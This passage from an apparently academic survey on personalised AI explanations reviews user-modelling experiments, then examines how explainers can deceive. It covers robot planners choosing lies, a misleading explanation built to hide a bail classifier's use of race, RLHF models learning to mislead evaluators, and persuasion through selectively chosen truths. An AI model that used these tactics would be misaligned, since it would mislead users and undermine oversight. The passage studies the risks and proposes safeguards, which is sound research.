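*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the form of the explanation rather than the reasons in it. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture that highlighted parts of the scene. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew they could recognise a wrong suggestion by its explanation, which would refer to something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio.

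In the first experiment, 30 people tried all three formats. They liked sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with pictures. They took longer to read decision trees but were less likely to make two mistakes in a row with them. A person's favourite format wasn't necessarily the one that helped them most.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a system that balances the two. It keeps one set of probabilities, $d_P$, that favours the formats a person has liked, and another, $d_T$, that favours the formats with which they have made few wrong turns. It chooses a format using a mixture of the two:

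$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1 - \lambda)\, d_T$$

A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it is 90% confident that they will take the correct turn, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and if it is 90% confident that they will take a wrong one, $\lambda$ is 0.1. Suppose someone dislikes decision trees but makes few mistakes with them, so that $d_P$ gives trees a probability of 0.1 and $d_T$ gives them 0.6. The probability that the system shows a tree is then 0.15 when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and 0.55 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

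Each of the 60 participants used the balanced system and one alternative.

| Alternative | Participants | Wrong suggestions accepted | Perceived fit with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random format | 12 | Fewer with the balanced system (p = 0.03) | Better with the balanced system (p = 0.04) |
| Preferences only | 12 | Fewer with the balanced system (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
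| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People also took fewer unnecessary steps with the balanced system than with the one that followed only their preferences (p = 0.04). But during the drive, they rated the preference-based explanations more positively (p = 0.02). A system that learned only from these ratings would therefore have moved towards explanations that led to more mistakes.

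These results are tentative because none would remain significant after a standard correction for the 20 tests the paper reports for this experiment. The last row of the table is the most important for a designer, because it shows that always using sentences, which requires no user model, did about as well as the balanced system. Silva and colleagues infer that their system could match the best format in a new setting without a preliminary study, but 12 people are too few to show that two strategies are equally good. The system also needs access to the correct turn in order to predict and count mistakes, and a real assistant that gives wrong advice usually lacks that information.

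### Students who skip explanations

Research on tutoring systems has mostly used broad traits as the user model. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied a program that gives hints to students learning an algorithm for solving constraint problems. They compared students who could read why they had received each hint with students who couldn't. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but poor readers tended to find them more confusing.

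Students with low conscientiousness learned more when explanations were available, while highly conscientious students learned less. Students low in *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy demanding thought, spent less time on the explanations. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) therefore changed how explanations were delivered to students low in both traits. The content stayed the same, but the first page opened automatically with each hint instead of waiting for a click. If students tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading, though 7 of the 10 who saw the message dismissed it.

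The analysis covered 20 students with the new version and 16 with the original. The new group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the original group. On average, the new group achieved 0.7 of the largest possible learning gain, compared with 0.2 for the original group. This effect is very large (d = 2.88), but such small groups are weak evidence for it. The two students in the original group who spent longest on the later pages also learned very little, so reading time probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

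All the students in the study had both traits, which the researchers had identified with questionnaires. The experiment therefore suggests that students like these benefit when explanations open automatically, but it can't show that a tutor needs to know a student's traits, because students with other traits might have benefited just as much. Bahel and colleagues also describe a study by Hostetter and colleagues that changed the content. In that study, the tutor gave different reasons to students who wanted to learn and students who wanted to finish quickly, and this improved learning. Its user model held students' goals instead of their traits.

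Explanations may not suit readers even when the system knows which category they belong to. Vázquez and colleagues asked people whether explanations of a farming plan were meant for AI experts, farming experts or non-experts. People correctly identified 90% of the explanations for AI experts but 23% of those for non-experts, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Ibanez, in a student project at Delft University of Technology, compared adaptive with fixed explanations of a robot's behaviour. The 40 participants did not supervise the robot better or trust it more when the explanations were adaptive.

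### When a benefit appears

The table includes two earlier experiments that modeled the user's beliefs about the target model or the subject: Soni and colleagues' test with simulated misconceptions and Robrecht and colleagues' Quarto tutor.

| Study | What the system modelled | What the researchers measured | Which condition did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matarese and colleagues, 55 people | The user's next action | Knowledge of the task | Neither rule; people without a tutor beat most tutored groups |
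| Buçinca and colleagues, 628 people | The choice most people would make | Later decisions without help | Predicted contrast, over conventional explanations |
| Lai and colleagues, 118 people | Words each reader considers relevant | Accuracy with AI help | No significant difference |
| Lai and colleagues, 161 people | Words a panel considers relevant | Accuracy with AI help | Filtered highlights, on new reviews only |
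| Silva and colleagues, 60 people | Preferences and mistakes for each format | Wrong suggestions accepted | Balanced system, over random or preferred formats but not over sentences alone |
| Bahel and colleagues, 36 people | Two personality traits | Learning | Explanations that opened automatically |
| Soni and colleagues, 40 people | Which of five sets of false beliefs the user held | Quiz about the robot | Personalised explanations |
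| Robrecht and colleagues, 199 people | Understanding of each fact, plus four features of the user | Knowledge of the game | Full user model, over a fixed explanation |

User models showed a benefit most often when the alternative was weak, such as random formats, highlights full of irrelevant words, or explanations that most students never opened. Silva and colleagues' system lost its advantage when the alternative was one well-chosen format for everyone. Robrecht and colleagues' fixed explanation was also a weak alternative because it was much shorter.

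It also helps if people make mistakes that the system can predict. Soni and colleagues designed their experiment to ensure this. Buçinca and colleagues could predict which exercise people would wrongly choose because they had collected many earlier answers. By contrast, the individual models in Lai and colleagues' first study had to learn a person's opinions from as few as 11 words, and they didn't improve accuracy.

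The two experiments with the clearest gains from changing an explanation's content used models of people in general. Buçinca and colleagues predicted the same mistake for everyone, and Lai and colleagues used the same panel's opinions for every reader. Soni and colleagues' study is the best evidence for estimating each person's beliefs instead, but it was small.

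## Wrong user models and explanations chosen to persuade

In those experiments, user models mostly helped or made no difference, but they can also do harm. If the model is wrong, the explainer may leave out the one thing the user needed to hear. An explainer with a bad objective can also use an accurate model to mislead the user.

### When the explainer is wrong about the user

Shvo and colleagues return to Mary and her housemates to show how a wrong user model can spoil an explanation. Bob, who knows about the hole in the roof, only needs to hear that it rained, but Mary can go wrong in several ways:

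- She forgets that Bob knows about the hole, so she mentions both the hole and the rain. He understands, but he hears more than he needs.
- She confuses him with Tom and mentions only the hole. Bob still doesn't know why the floor is wet.
- She thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, so she says nothing.

*Adequacy* rules out these mistakes. An explainer's beliefs are adequate for a given listener and fact if the statements it thinks would explain the fact to that listener are exactly the ones that would. Mary can be wrong about much of Bob's life, but she has to be right about whether each statement she could make about the floor would explain the fact to him.

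Shvo and colleagues prove that if the explainer's beliefs are adequate and it knows which explanations the listener prefers, then the explanation it considers best for the listener really is the best. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is mainly useful as a list of what the explainer has to get right. The adequacy condition is stricter than any one explanation requires, because misjudging a single statement violates it, even a statement the explainer would never choose. Mary also can't check whether she meets the condition by examining her own beliefs, because they seem true to her whether or not they are.

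A designer therefore needs to know how often the explainer has to be right about the user. In the loan example, the applicant probably knew that income counted against them. Suppose now that informed applicants already count income with a probability of 0.95, and uninformed applicants with a probability of 0.05. Neither type is likely to know about time at address.

| Factor named | Gain for an informed applicant | Gain for an uninformed applicant |
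|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Income | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The reflexive explainer names income to everyone. A rational explainer that takes the applicant to be informed names time at address. If $q$ is the probability that the applicant really is informed, the two choices are equally good when

$$0.18 = 0.02\,q + 0.38\,(1 - q)$$

which gives $q = 0.20/0.36$, or about 0.56. If the explainer is right less often than that, it would do better to ignore its user model. Being right half the time isn't enough, because a mistake loses 0.20 compared with naming income, while being right gains only 0.16.

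The explainer's gain depends on how often it is right about applicants, not on how confident it is. An explainer that is 90% sure its applicants are informed, when only 30% are, would name time at address and gain 0.18 each time, while the reflexive explainer would gain 0.27 on average.

### Asking, hedging and falling back

Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer unsure of what the listener believes could ask, learn a better user model, or choose an explanation that works for every set of beliefs the listener might have.

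If the bank's explainer asks what an applicant already knows and gets a truthful answer, it can name time at address to informed applicants and income to uninformed ones. At the break-even point, this raises the average gain from 0.18 to 0.27, so asking is worthwhile only if the question itself reduces the gain by less than about 0.09. An explainer whose 90% confidence in the applicant's type is justified would gain only 0.02 by asking. If one answer in five is wrong, asking adds at most about 0.05. The explainer should ask an open question, such as what the applicant thinks the reasons were, because "Did you know that your income counted against you?" already tells the applicant about income.

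The explainer could also hedge by naming both factors, which gains 0.20 for an informed applicant and 0.56 for an uninformed one. At the break-even point, the second factor is worth adding if the penalty for adding it is below 0.18. Hedging becomes less attractive as the number of user types grows, because the explanation gets longer. In Soni and colleagues' experiment, people learned less from explanations designed for every type of user than from explanations designed for their own type.

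Vasileiou and colleagues hedge differently, by letting the probabilities in their user model reflect the explainer's uncertainty about the user. They still treat the system's own knowledge as certain, so their method allows for errors about the user but not about the target model.

Defaulting to the reflexive choice, income, makes sense when the explainer has no idea which type the applicant is. With $q = 0.5$, naming income gains 0.20 on average and naming time at address gains 0.18. Time at address is the more cautious choice, because it gains 0.18 for both types, while income gains almost nothing for informed applicants. Naming income suits a designer who wants the best average, and naming time at address suits one who wants every applicant to learn something.

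Listeners can sometimes correct the mistake themselves. If Mary mentions only the hole, Bob might realise that she thinks he knows about some rain, but only if he knows that she chose her explanation to suit him.

### Reconciling models with falsehoods

An accurate user model prevents these mistakes, but the explainer may still have the wrong aim. A small change to model reconciliation can turn explanation into deception. When Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the method, they required every correction to agree with the system's own model, and they noted that a planner without this requirement could deceive people. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati worked out what such a planner would do.

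In their example, Dave asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump room, but Dave's old floor plan shows a more direct route from the engine room. That route is no longer usable because of rubble. The robot has several ways to convince Dave that its plan is best:

| What the robot says | True? | Number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in two places on the direct routes | Yes | 2 |
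| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | No | 1 |
| Rubble is blocking that door | No | 1 |

After any of these explanations, Dave can't think of a better route, so all three count as successful. If success scores 1 and each correction subtracts 0.1, the truth scores 0.8 and each lie scores 0.9. Preferring short explanations does little harm when every candidate is true, but it favours lying once the designer allows false ones.

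Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the denial of the door a *lie of omission*, because it removes something from the robot's model, and the invented rubble a *lie of commission*. Lies are harder to find than true explanations. If each model contains 20 facts and the models differ in three, there are only eight sets of true corrections to try, but up to $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible models to search for a lie. The size of this search is less of an obstacle because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a language model could suggest believable inventions.

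The robot can use the same search to defend a plan that was never its best, by finding beliefs that would make the plan look best. It can also deceive Dave without telling him anything. If it takes the route he expects, he won't ask questions, even if it is really going to the pool to relax.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked 147 people about such white lies. One group judged a person who misled a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third judged a person who misled a robot. Across the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against the deception, and they were more comfortable with it when the robot was deceived. The questions described a lie as "fine" and gave a reason for it, which encouraged agreement, so the differences between groups are more informative than the overall level of approval.

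Participants also considered an explanation that was accurate but not faithful. It was true of the building, but the explainer hadn't used it to plan the route. When both teammates were human, only 15% objected. Most people apparently don't mind an unfaithful explanation if it is accurate, so their approval can't show that an explanation is faithful.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a planner tells these lies only if someone programs it to. They recommend that designers either leave the behaviour out or get users' consent in advance. Language models, however, can learn to mislead people without anyone programming them to.

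### Rewarding agreement or trust

Suppose the bank has recorded the wrong moving date for an applicant, so time at address counted against them by mistake. They will probably check the date and appeal if they are told about time at address, but will probably accept the refusal if they are told about income, which they expected. An explainer rewarded for helping applicants understand would name time at address, while one rewarded for acceptance would name income, even if both used the same user model. The income explanation would still be true, and a reflexive explainer would give it too, so nobody could detect the bad objective from this case alone.

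Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built an explainer with this kind of objective. They started with a bail classifier that used race and gender. Their user model listed which features people would want such a classifier to use and which they would object to. The explainer searched for simple rules that included the desired features, left out race and gender, and matched the classifier's outputs as closely as possible. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier after seeing this explanation as after seeing the classifier's actual rules.

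Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly and so can reward answers that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes an example in which a model picked fragments of a text to support a wrong answer. The model did this before and after RLHF, but after RLHF its evidence convinced the human evaluators.

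*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the harm from *paltering*, which means misleading people with selected truths. In a test where people made decisions after talking to an AI assistant, the estimated effect of paltering on the quality of their outcomes went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after it. Paltering was about as harmful as unverified claims before RLHF and became the most harmful of the study's four tactics after it.

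In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge whether 20 statements were true, then let them revise their answers after feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong label without an explanation. The deceptive explanations were less convincing when their conclusions didn't follow from their reasons. The explanations were about news headlines and trivia, so the study doesn't show how well people would spot a false explanation of an AI model's own reasoning.

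Current AI systems are also highly persuasive in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people, though it didn't study explanations of AI decisions. AI changed people's political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and increased charitable donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing inaccuracy.

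The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. When it was limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Removing the user model might therefore do little to make an explainer less persuasive, while limiting its explanations to a sentence or two might do more. The effect on attitudes also fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that could be too late for an applicant who had only a month to appeal.

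Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, argue that explanations should also persuade people that an AI system is worth using, by appealing to logic, credibility and emotion. They point out that people may disregard an accurate explanation that doesn't address their concerns. This is a good reason to make explanations relevant and readable, but it doesn't justify rewarding trust itself. Users should trust the system less when it is wrong, and Liu, Su and Lease themselves want trust to be appropriate.

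### Filling the gaps

People tend to complete a partial explanation for themselves, which makes persuasion easier. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that this is a particular risk with language models, because people assume that a model handles language as they do. For example, if an explainer highlights the word "terrible" in a review that a model classified as negative, the reader may suppose that the model understood the complaint, when it might react to that word in any sentence.

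Their paper sets three conditions for avoiding the trap. The explanation must be faithful and complete, and it must take account of the user's mental model. An explainer that selects what to include can't give a complete explanation, though Miller's survey found that people rarely expect one. The paper also makes a more practical proposal, which is to ask users what they have understood and correct any false conclusions. This would also catch errors in the user model. The paper is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often people fall into the trap.

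An experiment with loan decisions shows that explanations can make people too willing to accept advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants made a decision on each application, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their decision. The advice was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations, while the others could explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard or a chat.

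| Explanations | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat with a language model | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of interface made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer. The chat with a language model was significantly worse than the dashboard in this respect, but the scripted chats were not. People who used the language model were also the worst at identifying which features mattered to the AI, even though they spent the most time on the study. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

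He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, but they didn't measure this directly. The results don't show that user models cause over-reliance. Only one version adapted to the user by design. It steered the conversation towards the features the user had given as reasons for their first decision, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary scripted chat. The researchers added the GPT-4 version as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so its result needs repeating with newer models.

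### Allowing only faithful explanations

The most obvious safeguard is to remove every unfaithful explanation from the candidates before the explainer chooses one. This would stop the robot from inventing rubble, but it might not stop the misleading bail explanation, depending on how the designer tests for faithfulness.

A common test of an explanation is how often its rules give the same output as the model it explains. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can score perfectly on this test and still mislead. Suppose a classifier uses race, and everyone of one race in the data lives in one postcode and everyone else lives in another. A rule about postcodes would then predict every output without mentioning race. To detect the classifier's use of race, a tester has to change race while keeping the postcode the same and see whether the output changes.

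Even a perfect test wouldn't prevent misleading selection. Suppose an AI system made ten decisions, of which six were right, and the explainer can show a user three of them. The user starts with no idea how accurate the system is and assumes that the explainer picked the three at random. If $r$ of the three were right, the user's best estimate of the system's accuracy is

$$\frac{r + 1}{3 + 2}$$

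A user who sees three right decisions estimates 80%, and one who sees three wrong decisions estimates 20%. Two right and one wrong lead to 60%, which matches the record. The explainer can therefore move the user's estimate a long way in either direction using only true cases. The user is misled because they are wrong about how the explainer chose the cases. If they knew that it always showed successes when it could, they would learn from three successes only that there had been at least three. It is therefore useful to tell users how the explainer chooses, in addition to checking each explanation.

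### Rewarding accurate predictions

In this example, an explainer rewarded for trust would show three right decisions, while one rewarded for an accurate estimate would show two right and one wrong. In the loan example, a reward for accurate prediction would also favour mentioning time at address, if the test included cases where only that changed. Without such cases, an explainer that never mentioned time at address could get a perfect score. The same problem arises with race and postcodes, because someone who believed the postcode rule would predict every decision correctly as long as postcode matched race. Someone other than the explainer's developer should therefore choose the test cases.

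The explainer also has to be rewarded for correct predictions of the target model, not just for correct decisions. In He and colleagues' experiment, the groups' average accuracy was between 62% and 67%, but always following the AI would have scored 70%. An explainer rewarded for correct decisions could therefore have succeeded by persuading people to agree every time, even when the AI was wrong. Separately scoring people's decisions on the cases the AI got wrong would reveal this.

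### Keeping a common record

A bank can also record all the factors behind each decision and note which one it gave the applicant. This preserves the common record that reflexive explanations provide, while still letting the explainer choose what to say first. An applicant who opened the record would see that time at address had affected the decision and could correct the date.

Many applicants wouldn't open the list, and some who did wouldn't understand it. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used the dashboard could see several explanations of each decision, yet they abandoned correct answers more often than people who had no explanations. The list can also hide information, as with Hwang and colleagues' merged racial categories.

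The record is more useful to a supervisor, who can compare thousands of cases. If time at address often contributed to refusals but the explainer rarely mentioned it to applicants who had grounds for appeal, the supervisor could see a pattern that no single explanation would reveal.
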